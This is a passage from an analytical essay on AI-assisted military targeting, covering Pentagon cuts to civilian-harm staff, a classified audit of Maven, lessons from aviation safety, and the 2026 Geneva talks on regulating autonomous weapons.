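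The department now uses software for some of the work. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported in July that it had developed an AI assistant to speed the work up. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which summarises that reporting, adds that the centre shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and that those who remained were not allowed to investigate Minab. Service members now use Maven and a program called AskSage to assess which civilians are near a target. To check these assessments, an auditor would have to compare them with who was actually there, which the database and the missing staff would have helped to establish.

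### The secret evaluation of Maven

On 10 February 2026, 18 days before the strike on Minab, the Department of War's inspector general completed an evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, had integrated Maven. The public entry for the report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, gives its title, its number and a single recommendation, which is still open and whose text is classified.

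An evaluation of Maven's work with images might have covered what happens when an image is old or a building has changed its use, but it could equally have been about budgets or training. The public does not know what it covered, or whether anyone choosing targets at Central Command had read it by 28 February. The entry does not class the recommendation as significant, but that is hard to interpret without the text.

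A secret audit can still do some good. Auditors can describe weaknesses that an enemy would exploit, and members of Congress with access can press the department about them. In June the inspector general announced a follow-up check on open recommendations from five earlier reports, including the one on Maven.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (OIG) calls a recommendation "resolved" once managers have agreed to it or proposed a suitable remedy, and "closed" only after verifying that they carried it out. A resolved recommendation may therefore not have been carried out yet. When the OIG published its November 2024 evaluation of how effectively the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office governed and bought AI, one of the two recommendations was closed and the other was resolved but not yet closed.

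The department could release more without helping an enemy, such as whether the Maven recommendation concerned accuracy, data or training, and when officials must act on it. The Department of War OIG also lists a classified evaluation with 14 open recommendations, but discloses nothing about them except their number.

### How civil aviation learns from mistakes

Falco and colleagues drew many of their ideas from civil aviation, which has become remarkably safe for something so complicated.

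| | American civil aviation | American military strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The National Transportation Safety Board is separate from the regulator and the airlines | Investigators usually work for the department that carried out the strike |
| Access to data | Airliners carry recorders, and investigators can usually examine the wreck | Records vary by system, and the site may be in enemy territory |
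| Publication | The board publishes its findings and recommendations | The department decides what to release |
| Protection for people who report errors | Crews can report mistakes to NASA in confidence, with limited protection from penalties | Commanders can use an investigation's findings to discipline those involved |

GAO is independent, but it mostly reviews programmes rather than single strikes. Access to data can fail even between allies, as it did after the Tornado shootdown. A board investigating one accident might treat that failure as bad luck, whereas the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which follows up the work of Britain's National Audit Office, can ask whether it will happen again.

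Protection for people who admit mistakes may be the hardest thing to copy. An analyst who almost put a school on a target list has good reason to keep quiet if admitting it could end his career, but other analysts need to hear about the mistake. Falco and colleagues cite good evidence that reporting near misses and acting on them improves safety. The US Air Force already offers this kind of protection when it investigates its own crashes. One board promises witnesses confidentiality so that it can find the cause, and a separate investigation produces a report for release without using that testimony. Separate investigations might also work for mistaken strikes, as long as the promise of confidentiality did not shield anyone who had knowingly taken a reckless risk.

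Civil aviation is less open than its reputation suggests. Airlines disclose individual incidents voluntarily. A research corporation, MITRE, analyses the combined data, and the public sees only what a joint safety team approves. Falco and colleagues would require anonymous disclosure. Even the existing airline practice would be an improvement for an armed force. The Pentagon could publish how many proposed targets its reviewers rejected last year because the records were out of date, without identifying any of the targets. At present it does not reliably collect such lessons even from buying AI, and defence officials told GAO that their policies did not require them to.

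The comparison with airlines fails because armed forces have different incentives. An airliner crash is impossible to overlook, and an airline with a bad record loses passengers. When a military strike hits the wrong house, only the neighbours may notice, and the force responsible may benefit if nobody else finds out.

### What auditors can find and what they can compel

The best argument for audit is that commanders look at particular targets, while some errors show up only across thousands of records. Suppose auditors had picked 300 military sites at random from the American target database in 2025 and compared each with a recent satellite image. If 18 in every 1,000 entries were out of date, as assumed earlier, the auditors would have expected to find five or six errors, with less than a 0.5% chance of finding none. At 15 minutes a site, the job would have taken 75 hours.

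Such a sample would probably have missed the Minab school. But five errors in 300 would have shown that the true rate was probably between 0.5 and 4 per cent, so an opening attack on 1,000 sites might include five to 40 wrong ones. Central Command would then have had a specific reason to check its list. The method would catch only changes visible from above, such as a playground or a new wall.

GAO and the inspector general asked mostly about plans, positions and meetings. These matter, and documents are quicker to check than outcomes, but a project could satisfy every question in GAO's survey and still label a school as a naval site. An auditor with standing access to logs and databases could check a small sample of records every month, which would also reduce the delay. The Pentagon would have to let outsiders see live target records, and the secretary's power to stop sensitive audits suggests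 it might resist.

Neither office can order the Pentagon to hire the seven missing people. Their influence depends on Congress, which can turn a recommendation into law or withhold money. Some members are receptive. Three Democratic senators wrote in September that adopting AI seemed to have taken priority over governing it, according to Military Times. Even a law may not be enough, though, since the law already required the civilian-harm centre when the department let it decline.

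Giving auditors a veto over weapons would solve that problem but make them part of the approval chain, so somebody else would have to audit their decisions. A milder rule would let them set a deadline for resolving each serious finding. After that date, the department could keep using the program only if a named official accepted the risk in writing. Investigators would then know which official had been warned if the program later selected the wrong building as a target.

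## Prohibition: the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

An official who accepts a risk in writing can still approve the weapon. A prohibition would remove that option, even for a force with good test results and a clean audit. On 21 November 2026, after more than ten years of talks in Geneva, 128 states agreed to work on an international instrument on autonomous weapons until 2028, but they did not decide whether it would be binding.

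Most supporters of a treaty now want to prohibit only those autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or attack people, and to restrict the rest.

### The two-part proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works in war zones and promotes the law of armed conflict, set out an influential version of this proposal in 2021. This version would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. One example is a weapon that keeps learning after launch, so that what it treats as a target may change. It would also prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly.

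All other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits:

- They could attack only objects that are military by nature.
- Their users would have to limit how long they operate, over what area and on what scale, so that a person can still judge each attack.
- Armed forces would use them only in certain situations, for example where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- People would have to supervise them and be able to intervene or switch them off in time.

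The phrase "military by nature" excludes objects that the law of armed conflict lets a force attack because of their location or use, such as a bridge on a supply route or a house where fighters store ammunition. A missile launcher is military wherever it stands, but the house becomes a civilian object again when the fighters leave. A machine may be able to recognise a launcher by its shape, but the shape of a house does not show whether fighters are using it. ICRC (2026) repeated this limit, and the ban on targeting people, in a paper for the experts who met in Geneva in August and September.

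A similar reason supports the special rule for people. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and many states acknowledge that machines have trouble recognising this. But people and objects are hard to separate, because a tank usually has a crew. The proposal would let a machine select and destroy a tank, killing the four people inside, but not select a single soldier standing beside it.

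The hypothetical drone that searches a patch of desert for missile launchers would probably be legal under these rules, provided its operator could call it off, but it would probably be illegal near a city. A cautious Pentagon review might also rule out using it there, but the Pentagon could later reverse that decision.

### Responsibility, dignity and unpredictable effects

In his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone is answerable for the deaths it causes. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could make choices they did not foresee. The officer who sent it could not control those choices. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed, so using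 such a weapon was wrong. He compared it to using child soldiers, who may act outside their commanders' control but are too young to bear full responsibility.

Sparrow's argument is weakest on the officer. If she knows that a weapon wrongly attacks one lorry in 200, she can answer for taking that risk, much as a gunner can answer for firing shells that sometimes fall short. The argument is therefore more persuasive for weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, which the ICRC would prohibit anyway, than for a well-tested weapon with a narrow task.

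Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School in New York, made a different argument in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012. He thinks people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill. In a court, the right to a fair hearing requires not just a correct verdict but people who can weigh the evidence and ask whether a rule fits the case. Asaro holds that the law of armed conflict also presupposes human judgement, and that killing someone is arbitrary if no person has considered whether it is justified. A machine that matches a sensor reading to a profile has not considered that question, even when the match is correct. His argument is also about dignity, since he objects to treating a human being as an object for a machine to sort.

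Critics can point out that a gunner who shells a trench rarely considers the individuals in it either. Asaro's defenders could reply that the gunner's officer has decided to attack that trench at that moment, whereas an officer using an autonomous weapon may have decided only to attack whatever fits a description within an area. This reply is stronger for a weapon that searches a district all day than for one that searches a single trench for two minutes.

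The argument from unpredictable effects is more practical. Suppose a weapon searches an area for a launcher. In 95 per cent of cases it finds the launcher on an empty road and no civilians die. In the other 5 per cent the launcher is passing a market, and 20 civilians die. The commander can expect an average of one civilian death per attack, but someone choosing the moment of attack could see the market and wait. A legal assessment before launch has to cover every place where the weapon might strike, and the larger the area and the longer the search, the less she can learn from it about the actual attack.

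### Enforcement and lost precision

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, gave the standard case against a ban in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They expect autonomy to arrive in small steps. At first, an operator picks a tank and the missile follows it. Later missiles pick the best tank in a group, and then find the group themselves, until the operator only watches. No single step looks like the creation of a killer robot, so there is no obvious place for a treaty to draw the line. A state that respects the ban may also have to fight one that does not.

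Anderson and Waxman's other main objection is that if autonomous weapons eventually hit the right target more often than soldiers do, a ban will lead to civilian deaths that the weapons would have prevented. They prefer gradual rules, built from national weapons reviews and shared standards, that can change along with the technology.

The objection about precision is stronger against a total ban than against the two-part proposal, which would still allow missile defence and some attacks on vehicles. The proposal would mainly rule out gains in precision from weapons that target people. Even Heller, who defends autonomous weapons, thinks machines may need decades to match soldiers in dense cities, if they ever do. A ban could therefore prevent few gains for many years, though it might be hard to repeal once it prevented more.

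The United States makes the related argument that existing law is enough. That law already forbids attacking civilians and using weapons that cannot distinguish them from fighters. In a working paper of 4 November, the United States wrote that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises the paper.

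General principles apply to new weapons, but each state interprets them for itself. In 1988 a US Army legal opinion concluded that using lasers against enemy soldiers was lawful. Other governments thought that deliberately blinding people caused unnecessary suffering. A specific ban, adopted in 1995 before any army had put blinding lasers into wide use, settled the question for the states that joined it, which numbered 111 by May 2026. However, armies gave up little by accepting that ban because they had other ways to stop a soldier, whereas many now regard autonomy as essential against drones and jamming.

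### If machines made fewer mistakes

If trustworthy evidence showed that autonomous weapons wrongly attacked half as many people as soldiers did, the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters well enough would fail, at least for the kinds of combat where they had been measured. Anderson and Waxman's argument about lost precision would also become much stronger.

Asaro's argument would still hold, because it never depended on the number of mistakes. Its supporters would have to say openly that keeping people in charge of killing justifies some additional deaths. Some would say so, and others would probably change their position.

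Good evidence about a weapon's errors would shrink the gap in responsibility that Sparrow describes, because a commander who has that evidence can be answerable for using the weapon. His argument would hold in a weaker form, since each remaining wrongful death might still have no one to answer for it.

The argument from unpredictability would still partly hold, because a low average can include a rare disaster. In a hypothetical comparison, soldiers make 20 wrongful attacks in every war. A fleet of identical machines makes two per war in 99 wars out of 100. In the remaining war, a fault shared by every machine leads them to mistake the enemy's lorries for missile launchers, and they make 800. The machines average about ten wrongful attacks per war, half the soldiers' total, yet a government could reasonably refuse to run a 1 per cent risk of 800. Soldiers also make mistakes in common, as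 the strike cell in Kabul did, but they don't run on shared software that can give them all the same fault at once.

Anderson and Waxman's doubts about enforcing a ban would not depend on the weapons' accuracy either. Their doubts might even grow if the weapons worked well, since a state would then have more reason to cheat.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. States add a protocol for each type of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. In 2023, according to United Nations (2025), the states in the talks told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning parts of a possible agreement. The states did not specify in the mandate whether that agreement would be legally binding.

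The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026, though the report is dated 4 September. The group had finally agreed on how to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system. An earlier draft in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had described it as a combination of weapons and technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the adopted version excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack decides the specific target and the timing.

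The elements say that states should keep such weapons under responsible human command, and that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Users should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and should be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. Developers and users should guard against biased data and automation bias.

Much of this resembles the ICRC's restrictions, but the prohibitions are weaker. ICRC (2026) had urged states in August to keep both the draft definition and the draft prohibitions. Afterwards it complained that the experts had failed to agree on what to prohibit and had only restated general principles. The law of armed conflict already forbids using a weapon that cannot comply with it, so a rule against doing so adds no new prohibition. The ICRC said that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons was left out of the final text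 despite wide support.

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version also dropped references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It covers only the law of armed conflict, while an earlier version covered all international law. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for these changes, but still considers the text a sufficient basis for a treaty. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement, and that both it and Russia preferred national guidelines to binding international rules.

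Governments explained their positions a few days later at a preparatory meeting, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. It agreed that people must control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how, and the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. The American delegate praised the definition and the passages on human judgement, and asked for several more years of work on how existing law applies. Austria said that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, and that another round of discussion would solve nothing. Panama proposed limiting the group's meetings to five days a year if it could only continue discussions.

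France took a middle position. It would have accepted a mandate to negotiate, but was willing to settle for whatever all states could support. It also listed practical questions the elements leave unanswered, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a weapon's power to change the parameters of its own mission. The second matters for the ICRC's proposal because a limit on area or time achieves little if the weapon can change it.

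### Consensus in Geneva and a vote in New York

On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the convention's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. A year earlier, the whole Assembly had adopted its previous resolution by 164 votes to 6, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

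Five votes against 163 don't block a decision in New York, but the convention in Geneva works by consensus, so a single formal objection is enough to block one there. Consensus gives the states with the most advanced weapons a reason to take part, since no majority can impose a rule on them, but it also lets any one of them block a rule the others want.

Counts of support for a treaty differ because they measure different things. By September, 76 states had called for negotiations, including a majority (70) of the convention's 128 members. At the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty. The 163 votes in New York came from a body with 193 members and were for a non-binding resolution, so some of those governments may be less committed than others.

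The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol quickly and argued that negotiators could settle the remaining questions during the talks. The United States wanted a non-binding document, arguing that states could apply it without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changed.

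| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First edition by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Brazil and five others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Another proposal before the conference | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

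ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding result. The ICRC continued to press for one. It had titled an October article *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026), and on the third day of the conference its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve human control over the use of force.

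Under the compromise, the experts will write an instrument that sets out how the law of armed conflict applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should carry it out. They must also consider whether that law needs further development. Their 2028 report is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. Nihon Jiji Shimbun, which read the adopted final document, reports that the word "negotiate" does not appear in the mandate. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations objected to the word and that the conference settled on "develop". But ABC Color reported that states had agreed to open formal negotiations. A government that favours a treaty may well describe the next two years in the same terms.

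The new mandate goes further than the old one, because the experts now have to write an instrument instead of collecting its elements. But they must again agree by consensus. In 2028 the United States or Russia can block a recommendation for a binding protocol, and Austria or Brazil can block a recommendation against one. Unless a country changes its position, another extension is likely.

The conference even failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, so it could not formally review how states were applying the convention's existing protocols. Stop Killer Robots also complained that delegates had shut civil society and observers out of many discussions, according to Anews.

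UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Brazil's ambassador was frustrated that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Afghan news agency Khaama Press.

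Supporters could take the issue elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. South Africa, which wants a binding agreement, warned at the preparatory meeting against leaving the convention, saying that separate talks could deepen divisions and lose states with different security interests.

The landmine treaty illustrates both sides' arguments. In 1997 a group of states, frustrated by the same consensus rule, negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention. More than 160 states joined, and many destroyed their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, decided to leave. A treaty without the major powers can change how most armies behave in peacetime, but its members may reconsider when a neighbour that never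 joined becomes a threat.

### Checking a ban on software

Even a treaty that every state signed would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos and take samples at a chemical plant. But autonomy may be only a software setting, as in the Patriot, and a drone's camera, engine and warhead look the same whether or not it is in autonomous mode.

Suppose inspectors examine 50 of an army's 1,000 drones. If 100 of the drones had a forbidden automatic mode, the inspectors would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. A clean sample would be good evidence about a physical part, such as an oversized fuel tank, but the army could install the automatic mode on every drone by radio the next morning. The army would also have good reason to keep the software away from foreign inspectors, who might learn how to deceive it.

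Evidence from the battlefield is ambiguous as well. If a drone hits a vehicle while the drone's radio link is jammed, the drone may have selected the vehicle itself, or an operator may have selected it before the link failed. The wreck may not contain enough memory to show which happened.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states use records to prove human control. A weapon system would store what the operator saw and did before each attack. The state would then deposit a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code computed from its data. Altering the record would produce a different code, and the code would reveal nothing about the operation. If investigators later questioned an attack, the state could give them the record to check against the deposited code.

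This would make it difficult to alter the record of an attack later, but a state could still leave a suspicious attack out of the system. The record would also show that an officer pressed a button but not whether he had thought about it, since even a 20-second approval would produce a valid fingerprint.

A ban can be useful even when verification is weak. The blinding-laser protocol does not provide for inspections, and neither do most of the rules on how soldiers fight. A clear prohibition gives military lawyers something definite to cite, makes suppliers wary and gives allies grounds to refuse help. These pressures work best on governments that care about their reputation, which is roughly what Anderson and Waxman feared. One part of the ICRC's proposal is also easier to verify than the other, because witnesses can sometimes see that a drone is targeting individual people but cannot see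 whether its user understood how it would behave.

### Strikes that a ban would not cover

The two-part proposal would not have prohibited any of the main strikes and shootdowns examined so far. In Minab, Tomahawk missiles flew to a building that people had approved as a target. The definition that the experts agreed in September explicitly excludes such an attack if people also set its time, which seems likely. The analysts in Kabul likewise chose a particular car, and the captain of the Vincennes chose a particular aircraft.

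The Patriot shootdowns come closer. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably count as an autonomous weapon, but it would be restricted rather than prohibited because it attacks missiles and aircraft. The crew that destroyed the Tornado made the decision to launch, however, so the restrictions would not have applied. If the battery had been firing automatically, the ICRC's limit on the situations in which such weapons may be used might have helped, since friendly jets were returning through the same airspace. Requiring only human supervision would have meant relying on people who had just been trained to trust the system.

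Lavender is the most awkward case for supporters of the proposal. The ICRC's ban on targeting people would forbid a program that marked a man as a militant and sent an armed drone after him without human approval. But the 20-second approvals that Abraham's sources described would be enough to put Lavender outside the ban. A prohibition that depends on whether a person decides could even encourage armies to add quick, nominal approvals to systems that would otherwise be illegal.

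Closing this gap by banning decision-support systems as a class would be difficult. The software that ranks targets may also compare satellite images, update a no-strike list or warn that a family has entered a courtyard. A ban broad enough to cover Lavender could remove tools that prevent mistakes, and armies would probably argue for years over whether it covered a searchable database.

States could instead prohibit a practice, such as attacking someone on a program's recommendation before a person has examined the underlying evidence. That rule would have covered the approvals Abraham's sources described, whichever program had produced the names. It might have changed nothing in Minab, because a reviewer could have opened the target's file and found the old label there. Enforcing the rule would require something like the audit logs already described. States would also have to negotiate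 it separately, because the experts who meet again in Geneva on 1 March 2027 have a mandate only for lethal autonomous weapon systems.
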